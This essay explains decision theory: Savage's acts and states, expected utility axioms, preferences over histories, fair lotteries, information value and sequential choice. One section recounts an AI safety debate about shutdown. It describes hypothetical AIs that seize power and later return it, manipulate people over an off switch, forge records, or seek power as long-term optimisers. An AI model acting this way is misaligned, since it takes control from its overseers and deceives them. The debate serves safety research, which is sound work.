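# Can Preferences over States of the World Represent Decisions That Involve Feedback, Other Agents and Change?

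## The standard model of an agent and the charge against it

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, among its options. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, though economists apply the same mathematics to families, firms and nations. The field goes back to letters about gambling that Pascal and Fermat exchanged in 1654. It took its modern shape when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) showed how to recover an agent's values from its preferences among gambles, and Leonard Savage (1954) showed how to recover its beliefs as well.

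The resulting model describes an agent by a preference ordering, a ranking of options from best to worst. A utility function and a probability function usually summarize this ranking. The first measures how much the agent wants each thing it might get, and the second measures how strongly it believes that the world is one way or another. Critics say the model leaves out too much of real decisions. People put off choices until they know more, and their acts change the circumstances in which they act later. They deal with others who are also making up their minds. Over a life, they come to consider possibilities and care about things that meant nothing to them before. Defenders answer that the model can represent all of this if it is set up properly. Whether they are right depends largely on what the model contains.

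### States, acts and outcomes

Most of the vocabulary comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the second edition of his 1954 book. A *state of nature* is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and is uncertain about. There are two states if the agent is uncertain whether a single egg is rotten, and 2¹², or 4,096, if it is uncertain which eggs in a dozen are rotten. Savage's broadest example is the entire past, present and future history of the universe, so a state need not describe the world at a single moment.

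An *outcome* is what the agent gets from an act in a given state of nature, described in every respect that matters to the agent. It can involve money, health, the approval of friends or, as Savage adds, the will of God. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if it is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Savage defines the act as this pairing of states with outcomes, so two ways of behaving that lead to the same outcome in every state count as one act.

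Suppose a grower is deciding whether to plant a new crop. It pays 100 if the soil suits it and −60 if not, and the grower thinks both cases equally likely. Not planting pays 0 either way.

| Act | Soil suits the crop (probability 0.5) | Soil does not suit it (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Do not plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, the grower should weight the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state in which it occurs, add up the results, and choose an act with the highest total. In symbols, where A(s) is the outcome of act A in state s, p is the probability function and u the utility function:

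EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A(s)), summing over all states s.

With utility equal to money, planting comes to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) = 20, and the grower should plant.

### From preferences to numbers

Utility need not equal money, though, and few growers could say what their utilities are. Decision theorists therefore start from the *preference relation*, which ranks options by "at least as good as", and derive utilities from it. The relation must be an ordering, meaning that it is complete and transitive. It is complete if the agent can compare any two options. It is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is also at least as good as A.

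Completeness is harder to defend than transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is hard to see why a rational person must be able to rank these. The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose a grower with a sack of wheat would swap it for barley, then swap the barley for oats, and then pay a little to swap the oats for the original wheat. The grower would willingly make each trade, but would end up with the same wheat and less money.

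If there are finitely many options, numbers can represent any preference ordering over them, with higher numbers for preferred options. But these numbers record only the order, so they can't be used to calculate expectations. For example, 100, 0 and −200 rank the grower's three outcomes in the same order as 100, 0 and −60, but replacing −60 with −200 lowers the expected value of planting to −50 and reverses the advice.

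Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived more than a ranking from preferences by adding lotteries, or gambles with known chances, to the options. Suppose a lottery pays 100 with probability p and −60 otherwise, and p is raised until the grower is indifferent between the lottery and a certain 0. If −60 has a utility of 0 and 100 has a utility of 1, the utility of the certain 0 equals p at that point. A grower who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent at p = 3/8, since 3/8 × 100 − 5/8 × 60 = 0. Planting is itself a lottery with p = 1/2, so it has a higher utility than the certain 0, and this grower plants. A more cautious grower might be indifferent only at p = 0.6. For that grower the certain 0 has a utility of 0.6 and planting still has 0.5, so the grower does not plant. Both growers maximise expected utility. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for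 temperature.

This procedure assumes that people judge lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supported this assumption by proving that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy ordering and two further axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

One of the two axioms is *continuity*. If B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that the agent would accept a small enough risk of any outcome, however terrible, for a modest gain. Many people object to this when the outcome is death and the gain is $10, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

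The other is *independence*. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with probability p, and C otherwise, is at least as good as one that yields A with probability p, and C otherwise. What two lotteries have in common should make no difference to the choice between them. The French economist Maurice Allais found in the early 1950s that people often violate independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Yet they also prefer a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34, where both pay nothing on the rest. No utility function for money fits both preferences. The first implies that 0.34 u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0), and the second implies that it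 is smaller.

A *representation theorem*, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, they can be described as maximising expected utility. It does not imply that the agent calculates expected utility. Thoma reports in *Decision Theory* that many decision theorists regard utility as only a convenient way to represent preferences, while others think it measures something real, such as the strength of a desire.

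### Savage's theorem, and why "preference over states" is a loose phrase

The probabilities in a lottery are given, but a grower has only an opinion about whether a field's soil suits a crop. Savage's theorem covers this ordinary case. Savage inferred the agent's opinion from its choices. For example, the grower could be offered two bets with the same prize, one won if the soil suits the crop and the other if it does not. A grower who is indifferent between the bets gives each state a probability of one half.

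Savage's axioms resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Preferences must again form an ordering. The counterpart of independence is the *sure-thing principle*, which says that when comparing two acts, the agent can ignore the states in which they have the same outcome. Savage motivated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would, so he buys it without knowing who will win. In place of continuity, Savage assumed that the agent can divide the states into events so improbable that changing an act's outcome in any one of them to any other outcome would not overturn a strict preference. Three further conditions are that the ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state, the size of a prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on, and the agent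 must not be indifferent to everything. Savage proved that, given all six conditions, exactly one probability function over states and one utility function over outcomes (apart from the choice of zero and unit) represent the agent's preferences.

Those are preferences over acts, as Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, make plain in their summary of the system. So "preference over states", a common shorthand for the whole approach, is loose. Savage's grower never ranks "the soil suits the crop" against "the soil does not suit it". States have probabilities, outcomes have utilities, and acts are what the grower ranks. Even the ranking of outcomes comes from the ranking of acts, because Savage defined preferring 100 to 0 as preferring an act that yields 100 in every state to an act that yields 0 in every state. (The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's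 later theory does let an agent rank states, since he treated states, acts and outcomes alike as propositions.)

The ranking also has to cover many acts that nobody could perform. Two states and the three outcomes 100, 0 and −60 allow 3² = 9 functions, and Savage's theorem requires preferences among all nine. The grower can perform two of them. The other seven include one that yields 100 whatever the soil is like, and one that yields 100 only if the soil does *not* suit the crop. It is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about these. The problem gets worse as outcomes are described in more detail, because some of the required acts would then produce, for example, "a good harvest from suitable soil" in the state where the soil is unsuitable.

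### The four alleged omissions

Complaints that decision theory is unrealistic are common, and many of them are weak. Jessica (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a post on a statistics blog, grants that people lack complete information, well-defined preferences and unlimited cognitive capacity. She replies that an idealised agent is still a useful benchmark because it puts an upper bound on how well anyone could do, and that someone unsure of the utility function can try several. This seems right, but a more serious charge is that the model cannot represent some features of decisions at all, so that even an ideal agent's conduct would fall outside it. That charge consists of four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

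1. The model omits *contingent choice*. A grower could try the crop in one corner of the field and decide about the rest after seeing how it does, but the table has no row for this. Philosophers who study sequences of decisions press the point.
2. The model omits *feedback*. Planting may itself improve or exhaust the soil, whereas the formula uses p(s), a probability that is the same whichever act the grower chooses. Jeffrey pressed this against Savage.
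3. The model omits *interaction*. The price of the crop depends on what the neighbours plant, and the neighbours are trying to guess what the grower will do. Game theorists have pressed this claim since von Neumann and Morgenstern.
4. The model omits *growth*. A blight that the grower has never heard of appears nowhere in the table, and in ten years the grower may care less about income and more about the birds in the hedge. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, among others, work on the discovery of new possibilities, and the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has raised the problem of preferences that change.

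The way the main theories are stated makes the charge somewhat plausible. Savage's and Jeffrey's theories both appear to concern one choice at one time. Savage intended this. He called acts and decisions "timeless" and held that an apparent chain of decisions is really a single decision about a plan.

The claims concern different parts of the model, which is a reason to consider them separately. The objection about contingent choice concerns the list of acts, and a longer list might answer it. Feedback is a problem for the probabilities. Interaction raises the question of whether another person's decision can count as a state of nature, since that person may be reasoning about the grower. Growth is a problem for the utilities and the lists of states and outcomes, and it is much less obvious how to extend those lists to allow for things nobody has thought of.

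### Three standards for "can represent"

Critics and defenders can also mean different things when they say that a model represents a decision. The least demanding standard is *formal* and requires only that some choice of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities fit what the agent does. The cautious grower's decision to leave the field empty is easy to represent in this sense, because a utility of 0.6 for the certain outcome of 0 fits it.

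A representation is *usable* if the agent could build the model and apply it. Suppose the grower decides each spring for ten years whether to plant, knowing whether each earlier year was good or bad. A complete plan needs an instruction for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible plans, a number with 308 digits. Each plan could serve as an act in Savage's sense, but no grower could list them all.

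A representation is *testable* if the model rules out some behaviour. When outcomes are only sums of money, expected utility theory rules out the choices that Allais described. The theory allows those choices if outcomes can also include "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400".

Describing outcomes in more detail can help a model pass the formal test but make it worse by the other two standards. Thoma points out that finely described outcomes lead to enormous decision tables, which ordinary agents cannot work through, and that the axioms may then rule out little.

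A related worry, which Bermúdez has argued for, is that no single version of decision theory can guide an agent's choices, assess whether they were rational, and explain and predict them. Buchak (2009), reviewing his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds this mostly convincing. She is less convinced by his further conclusion that no version can do even one of these jobs, and leans towards the view that a theory can be correct about which choices are rational without helping the person choosing. Thoma describes how this might happen. If most people are bad at working out expected utilities, they may do better by following simple rules of thumb, even though expected utility is still the right standard for judging their choices.

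## What preferences are about: end states, histories and fine-grained outcomes

Savage's outcomes include whatever matters to the agent. Some agents care only about how things turn out, while others also care about how they happened. "Preferences over states of the world" can therefore mean at least three things, namely preferences over end states, over histories, or over fine-grained outcomes. The complaint that decision theory ignores process is true only of preferences over end states.

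An *end state* describes the world at some later moment, but not how it got there. A *history* is the whole sequence of observations and acts. An *outcome* in Savage's sense can be as coarse as an end state, as detailed as a history, or more detailed still.

Suppose a dying man asks the grower to burn a box of letters unread, and the grower promises. In one history the grower keeps the promise. In another the grower reads every letter, tells nobody, and then burns them. Fifty years later the grower is dead too, and the world is the same either way, with no letters and nobody who knows what was in them. An agent who ranks only end states at that date must be indifferent between the two histories. An agent who ranks histories can prefer the one in which the grower keeps the promise. So can an agent who ranks outcomes, as long as "letters burned, promise kept" and "letters burned, promise broken"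 count as separate outcomes.

Let e(h) be the end state of history h. A utility function u over end states gives each history the utility u(e(h)), so two histories with the same end state get the same number. Every ranking of end states thus yields a ranking of histories, but most rankings of histories do not come from a ranking of end states. Suppose a lamp is off and someone can either press its switch once or leave it alone on each of three evenings. There are 2³ = 8 histories and only two end states. Four of the histories end with the lamp on, including one where it comes on the first evening and stays on and another where it stays off until the third. All four are equally good under any ranking of end states.

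Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's limit an agent to preferences over end states. But people often talk as if they do, and this has caused a long argument among AI safety researchers.

### Future states and everything else

Steven Byrnes, one of those researchers, drew a version of this distinction in 2021 while asking how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. An agent whose preferences are purely over future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing how the world will be after each is over, and typically long after. With any other kind of preference, the choice can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes's main example is an AI that wants humans to remain in control. An AI that only wanted humans to *end up* in control could take power from them now and give it back later.

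Byrnes also applied the distinction to the money pump. In one version, a diner pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then pays another cent to swap the mushroom pizza for a pineapple one, and so on. A diner who cares only about which pizza arrives is wasting money. But a diner who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen is buying cheap entertainment. The money pump shows that someone's preferences are self-defeating only if we already know what the preferences are about. (If we may always invent a preference that makes the behaviour sensible, the theory is in danger of ruling nothing out.)

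Byrnes first called the second category "preferences over trajectories", trajectory being another word for history. The phrase confused readers, and some took it too narrowly. He had meant it to cover everything, even a wish not to turn left at this moment, which ranks all histories containing that left turn joint last. So he replaced it with "other kinds of preferences", which is harder to misread.

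One reader objected that the distinction breaks down because the world contains records. If an author writes down every event in a logbook as it happens, a preference about the events can be restated as a preference about the contents of the logbook many years later. Byrnes granted an even stronger point. The laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of every particle at midnight on 1 January 2050 determines everything that happened before, and any ranking of histories up to then is also a ranking of end states. (The two histories of the letters end alike only in respects that somebody could notice.)

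But he thought this was a technicality, because a dislike of lying would turn into an unimaginably complicated preference about the positions of atoms in 2050. An agent that could tamper with the logbook would forge the entries, as one would expect of an agent that cares only about the future. If nobody could tamper with it, it would be more natural to say that the agent cares about the history, and that the logbook is part of how its designers made it care. This seems right. A ranking of end states can formally represent a concern for process, but no agent could build or apply that ranking.

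### Are preferences over histories still consequentialist?

Byrnes used "consequentialist" for agents whose preferences are about future states. Another critic replied that preferences over histories are consequentialist too, since what happens along the way is also a consequence of the agent's actions. This critic calls an agent consequentialist if it values each plan π at v(d(π)) for some function v, where d(π) is the history that results from carrying out π. Such an agent judges plans only by what would happen if it carried them out.

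This definition excludes concern for things that do not happen. Someone who wants to be able to switch off an AI wants it to be true that the AI *would* stop if they pressed the switch, even if they never press it. The critic pointed out that if an AI ranks histories by whether the switch is pressed and whether it then shuts down, it has a reason to manipulate the person into pressing the switch or leaving it alone.

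Byrnes answered that he was interested in how agents behave. An agent that optimises the state of the world in ten years will seek power and resources almost regardless of which state it wants, while an agent that cares only about the next five seconds will do this much less. The dispute was partly about terminology, and he began using "long-term consequentialist" for the first kind of agent.

Decision theorists use "consequentialism" in yet another sense. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* defines it as the principle that a choice at any moment depends only on what could occur later. A grower who burns the letters unread because of a past promise breaks this principle, but could still be a consequentialist by the critic's definition.

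The argument resumed in 2025, after Byrnes asked in a later essay why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and others expect powerful AI to be purely consequentialist. Commenters objected that Yudkowsky does not expect this, and that he and his colleagues apply utility functions to whole histories of the universe. Another reader had already pointed out that some technical papers on switching off an AI also apply them to histories, including one in which a history consists of an act, an observation and a second act. (Methods that reward an agent at each step also score histories.) Byrnes was not persuaded about Yudkowsky but added a caveat to the essay.

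The commenters and Byrnes also disagreed about which preferences count as being about future states. One commenter gave the example of wanting the universe to contain diamonds during the age of stars and paperclips afterwards, and considered this a preference about how the universe unfolds. Byrnes considered it purely about future states, because it doesn't depend on anything that happens while the agent is carrying out its plan.

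A more important complaint was that it is too easy to say that an AI could also care about other things. The commenter argued that anyone who proposes this should write down the utility function, including how the AI would trade "many paperclips" against "humans remain in control". The function might be so complicated that no AI would learn it. Byrnes admitted that he could not write it down, but replied that people pursue goals that nobody can write down either, such as "going to the football game", which mixes what they do on the way with what they expect afterwards.

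By this stage both sides accepted that a utility function can range over histories. They disagreed about whether anyone could specify a useful one, and the football game doesn't settle that. People act on vague concepts, but rarely under the pressure that a very capable optimiser would apply.

### The mother and the treat

Histories do not capture everything an agent might care about either. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) introduced such a case as an objection to John Harsanyi's utilitarianism. The economist Mark Machina later turned it into a story about a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either.

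| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail gets the treat | Abigail gets the treat |
| Give it to Benjamin | Benjamin gets the treat | Benjamin gets the treat |
| Toss a fair coin | Abigail gets the treat | Benjamin gets the treat |

No utility function over these two outcomes fits her preferences. If each has a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, but it would have to be higher to match her preference for the toss. No other utilities work either, because an average cannot exceed both of the numbers being averaged. Her preferences also violate *State Dominance*, the principle that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state.

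This principle is weaker than the sure-thing principle and harder to give up. Buchak's theory allows the choices Allais described by letting people give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. But Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) observe in *Counterfactual Desirability* that the theory can't accommodate the mother's preference, since it never ranks a lottery above all of its prizes.

The usual reply is that the table leaves out how the child was chosen. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". If the mother assigns a utility of 10 to either child getting the treat because she picked that child, and 12 to either child getting it after a fair toss, then tossing has an expected utility of 12 and she should toss. She no longer violates State Dominance, because tossing now has a better outcome than either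 alternative whichever way the coin lands.

An agent who ranks only end states cannot make this reply, at least if the end state is just a child with a treat. Whether an agent who ranks histories can make it depends on how much a history includes. Suppose the mother uses a coin with two heads. It lands heads and Abigail gets the treat, just as she would if a fair coin had landed heads. The visible events are the same, but Benjamin has been cheated because he could not have won. The fair toss is fair because the coin could have landed the other way.

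*Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) develops a theory in which the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of two patients with an equal claim to a hospital's only kidney, one of whom dies without it. Most people would think the death less bad if the hospital had held a fair lottery, since the patient who died would at least have had a chance of getting the kidney.

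Not everyone accepts this. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. The economist Paul Samuelson defended the separate evaluation of heads and tails on similar grounds. He argued that only one of them will come up, so what would have happened on tails should not "contaminate" a choice about heads. Bradley and Stefánsson call the view that only what actually happens matters *ethical actualism*. They show that this view does not by itself imply that an agent must evaluate heads and tails separately, so Samuelson's argument needs a further premise even if the view is true.

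To explain what the mother is doing, they have also proposed that the chance of a good has diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of a treat is worth more than half as much as the treat itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a chance c of getting the treat is worth √c to a child. Then giving it to Abigail outright is worth √1 + √0 = 1 in total, and tossing a coin is worth √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. The later paper by Bradley and Stefánsson leaves open whether the mother should add these chances to her outcomes or theorists should drop State Dominance.

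Suppose, as Machina's story continues, that the coin lands heads, so Abigail wins the treat, and Benjamin asks for another toss. He points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and that she faces the same choice again. Most parents would tell him that he has had his chance. But if her choices may depend only on what could happen later, she can't say this and should toss again, and the same would be true after every later toss. To give Abigail the treat and still be consistent, she has to count the first toss as part of the outcome.

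*When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people were less steady than Machina's mother. Subjects most often chose the option that was fair beforehand, but switched to the option with the fairer result once they knew the outcome of the lottery. The researchers consider one explanation that treats the switch as inconsistency over time and another that gives up consequentialism. The finding is awkward for the simple re-description under either explanation, because people who valued "this result, after a fair lottery" should have been content with the result.

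Whether the re-description is legitimate also depends on why the mother wants to toss the coin. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) distinguishes between valuing an uncertain prospect for itself and valuing it only for its possible outcomes. It argues that if a prospect is part of what someone ultimately wants, we cannot show they are irrational by pointing to the choices this leads them to make over time. The mother seems to care about giving each child a chance, whereas someone who tosses a coin to decide between two identical tins of soup is presumably just trying to make up their mind.

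### Impossible acts

More detailed outcomes have a drawback in Savage's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so "I drink lemonade" has a higher value in some states than in others. Savage's axioms require an outcome to have the same value in every state, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather".

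The *rectangular field assumption* is Broome's name for Savage's requirement that the agent rank every act, that is, every function from states to outcomes. With two states (hot and cold) and two outcomes (lemonade and cocoa), there are 2² = 4 acts, and all of them make sense. For example, one act is to drink lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it is cold. If the outcomes also mention the weather, there are four outcomes and 4² = 16 acts, but only the original four make sense. The other twelve include an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. With three kinds of weather, there would be six outcomes and 6³ = 216 acts, of which 8 make sense.

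Some acts that the assumption requires are merely bizarre. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay comparing Savage with Jeffrey, mentions an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains. We can at least imagine this and dislike it, whereas drinking lemonade in hot weather while it is cold is a contradiction.

The problem is worse in the mother's case because it affects the outcome that was meant to make her preference consistent with expected utility. To rank "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" by Savage's method, the mother must consider an act that yields this outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails. But a toss that Abigail wins either way is not fair. So the reply to Diamond assigns a utility of 12 to an outcome whose utility Savage's method cannot sensibly measure.

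Broome argued that if it is rational to value a result differently according to what else might have happened, the difference belongs in the description of the outcome. He also recognised that such descriptions fill Savage's theory with acts that make no sense. The philosopher James Dreier argued in 1996 that this does not matter very much. That is easier to accept if preferences over impossible acts are just a device for proving a theorem. But many philosophers think preferences are judgements that the agent actually makes, and it's unclear what the mother would be judging.

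Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem. Its agents rank only propositions they consider possible, so they need no opinion about fair tosses that one child is bound to win. Its recommendations also don't depend on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities, while those of Savage's theory can change if the outcomes leave out something that matters. But preferences no longer determine the agent's beliefs. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences while disagreeing about which of two events is more likely, which may be one reason economists have largely ignored the theory. Jeffrey's original version also has no propositions about what would have happened, so it can't easily represent the mother's reason for tossing the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson add such propositions and show that the extended theory can represent both her preferences and those in Allais's case.

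### Writing duties into outcomes

Moral philosophers use the same technique on a larger scale. Many people believe that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, but decision theory ranks acts by their outcomes and so seems unable to represent this belief. *Consequentialising* a moral theory means describing and ranking outcomes so that the best act is always the one that is right according to the theory. For example, every outcome of a lie can include the fact that the agent lied.

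The outcome can also specify who did what. Suppose someone could prevent two other people from breaking their promises by breaking one of their own. If every broken promise has a utility of −10, breaking the promise gives a total of −10 and keeping it gives −20, so the person should break it. We can represent a duty to keep one's own promises by lowering the utility of breaking one's own promise to −30 and leaving the utility of each promise broken by someone else at −10. Keeping the promise still gives −20, but breaking it now gives −30, so the person should keep it.

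Absolute prohibitions are harder to represent. Suppose someone must never kill an innocent person, whatever is at stake. If killing has a finite negative utility, such as −1,000,000, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. A utility of minus infinity makes every act with any chance of killing someone infinitely bad, so a one-in-a-billion chance is no better than a certainty.

A *lexical* ranking does better at first. It orders acts by their chance of killing an innocent person and uses everything else only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. This violates continuity, because no benefit can compensate for even a tiny increase in that risk. It also has absurd results. If driving medicine to a thousand patients carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian and staying at home carries none, the driver must stay at home.

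The prohibition could instead apply only above some level of risk, say 5%. But two independent acts that each have a 4% chance of killing someone together have a 7.84% chance (1 − 0.96²), so each act would be permissible but doing both would be forbidden. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of problem in 2006.

Some philosophers still defend lexical theories, mainly to make sense of precaution about catastrophes such as extreme climate change. Stefánsson has objected that these theories are far too sensitive to trivial differences when harm comes in degrees, as in public health, and their defenders have replied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the fault may lie with the moral theories rather than with expected utility theory. Nearly everything people do has some chance of killing someone, so anyone who believes in an absolute prohibition needs to explain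 what it requires under risk, whether or not they accept expected utility theory.

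## Choices that depend on what is learned later

We can easily add a row to the grower's table for trying the crop first and deciding afterwards. The objection about contingent choice is that the table lacks this row. Suppose a trial plot costs 10 and shows for certain whether the soil suits the crop. A *decision tree* is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. The grower's tree begins with the choice of whether to run the trial, continues with the result, and ends with the choice of whether to plant.

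A *plan* specifies what to do after each thing the agent might observe. The trial has two possible results and the grower can do either of two things after each, so four plans begin with a trial. Each plan is an act in Savage's sense, so it gets its own row.

| Plan | Soil suits the crop (0.5) | Soil does not suit it (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant now | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Do not plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
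| Test, then plant only if the soil suits | 90 | −10 | 40 |
| Test, then plant anyway | 90 | −70 | 10 |
| Test, then never plant | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Test, then plant only if the soil does not suit | −10 | −70 | −40 |

Testing the soil first and planting only if it is suitable is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−10) = 40, twice as much as planting now.

Such tables quickly become enormous. Five yes-or-no observations have 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of results. If a yes-or-no choice follows, a plan must include a choice for each set, so there are 2³² plans, or about 4.3 billion. An expected utility maximiser doesn't have to list them all, because they can find the better choice for each set of results separately and combine the 32 choices into the best plan. This method is called *backward induction*, because it starts at the end of the tree. It works because a plan's expected utility is an average over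 its parts, so improving one part always improves the whole. For the grower who decides each spring for ten years, it replaces a comparison of 2¹⁰²³ plans with 1,023 choices between planting and not planting.

Sometimes a decision can be represented formally as a single choice among plans, but the representation is unusable in practice. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) gives the example of chess. Ernst Zermelo's 1913 theory implies that each player has an optimal strategy, but the game is far too complicated for anyone to find it.

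### What free information is worth

If the trial were free, the grower's best plan would be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 instead of 20, so the grower should be willing to pay up to 30 for it. A less reliable trial is worth less. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the soil is like. Planting is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68 after a good result and 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28 after a bad one. The grower should plant only after a good result, and a free trial raises the value of the best plan to 0.5 × 68 = 34. If the trial is right only 55% of the time, planting is worth 28 after a good result and 12 after a bad one. The grower should plant either way, so a free trial neither raises nor lowers the value of the best plan.

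The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser's prospects worse. If e stands for a possible result and A for an act,

Σ p(e) · max EU(A | e) ≥ max Σ p(e) · EU(A | e),

where each sum runs over the results and each maximum over the acts. The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act for each result. The right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent who looks can still choose the same act after every result, and it is larger if some result would make a different act strictly better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

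The proof assumes that looking does not affect the outcomes, which is not always true. For example, asking whether there will be a surprise party spoils the surprise. The proof also assumes that the possible results are separate alternatives and that the agent will know which of them it has observed. Someone who glances at a dial without markings learns roughly where the needle is, but may not know exactly what they have learned. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. They argue that looking first is rational only when it is a way to do this.

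Good's assumptions are reasonable for the grower with a trial plot. But his theorem also assumes that the agent will use the information well by the agent's present standards, and some agents know that they won't use it that way.

### Ulysses and the sirens

Ulysses has to sail past an island where sirens sing so sweetly that sailors stay forever. He would most like to hear them and sail home freely. He can instead have his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. Suppose reaching home freely has a utility of 10, reaching home after being tied up 8, and staying on the island 0. What Ulysses should do depends on what he expects himself to do later, and decision theorists distinguish three approaches.

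| Plan | Naive Ulysses expects | Sophisticated Ulysses expects | Resolute Ulysses expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be tied to the mast | Home, humiliated (8) | Home, humiliated (8) | Home, humiliated (8) |
| Sail free, then go home | Home, no humiliation (10) | Life on the island (0) | Home, no humiliation (10) |
| Sail free, then stay | Life on the island (0) | Life on the island (0) | Life on the island (0) |

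A *naive* agent assumes it can follow any plan and starts on the best one. A naive Ulysses sails without being tied to the mast, hears the Sirens' song and never gets home. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want at each later point and plans around that, so a sophisticated Ulysses asks to be tied up. A *resolute* agent adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it is the plan.

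The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the sophisticated table has only two acts, being tied and sailing free. It treats Ulysses's later choice as a state of nature, with a probability of 1 for staying and 0 for going home. If Ulysses is less certain and thinks he will resist the song with probability q, sailing free is worth 10q, and he should refuse the ropes if q is above 0.8.

Turning a decision tree into a list of plans can lose information, because the list treats all the agent's later choices as if the agent could make them now. A sophisticated agent must count some of its future choices as part of the state of the world rather than as acts. The result is still an ordinary Savage table, but the shape of the tree alone is not enough to construct it.

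Resolute choice would not help Ulysses much, since the song changes what he wants. Its defenders intend it for people whose tastes stay the same but whose attitudes to risk lead them to depart from their plans.

### Hammond's argument for expected utility

The economist Peter Hammond argued that anyone who does not maximise expected utility is liable to depart from their plans in this way, even without a siren. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Hammond 1988) presents a full version of the argument. The argument concerns a rule that determines which options are acceptable at each choice point in a decision tree, and it has four main premises.

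1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule covers every finite decision tree, however artificial, and always names at least one acceptable option.
2. *Consistency.* The rule names the same options at a choice point whether that point lies inside a larger tree or begins a tree of its own.
3. *Consequentialism.* If two trees make the same lotteries over outcomes available, the rule leads to the same lotteries in both. The shape of the tree does not matter.
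4. *Continuity.* A tiny change in the chances cannot abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable.

The first three premises imply that the rule follows a preference ordering that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. To see why independence follows, suppose the agent would choose B over A. Now suppose a larger tree gives the agent this choice with probability p and gives C otherwise. By consistency, the agent still chooses B if it reaches the choice. But the larger tree offers the same two lotteries as a single choice between "B with probability p, otherwise C" and "A with probability p, otherwise C". By consequentialism, the agent must therefore choose the lottery containing B in the single choice too, as independence requires.

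Getting from there to expected utility requires continuity. Without it, the agent could follow a lexical ranking, such as one that puts avoiding a killing before everything else. The 1988 version also derives the agent's probabilities, using a fifth premise that the state of the world should not affect the choice if it does not affect what the agent receives.

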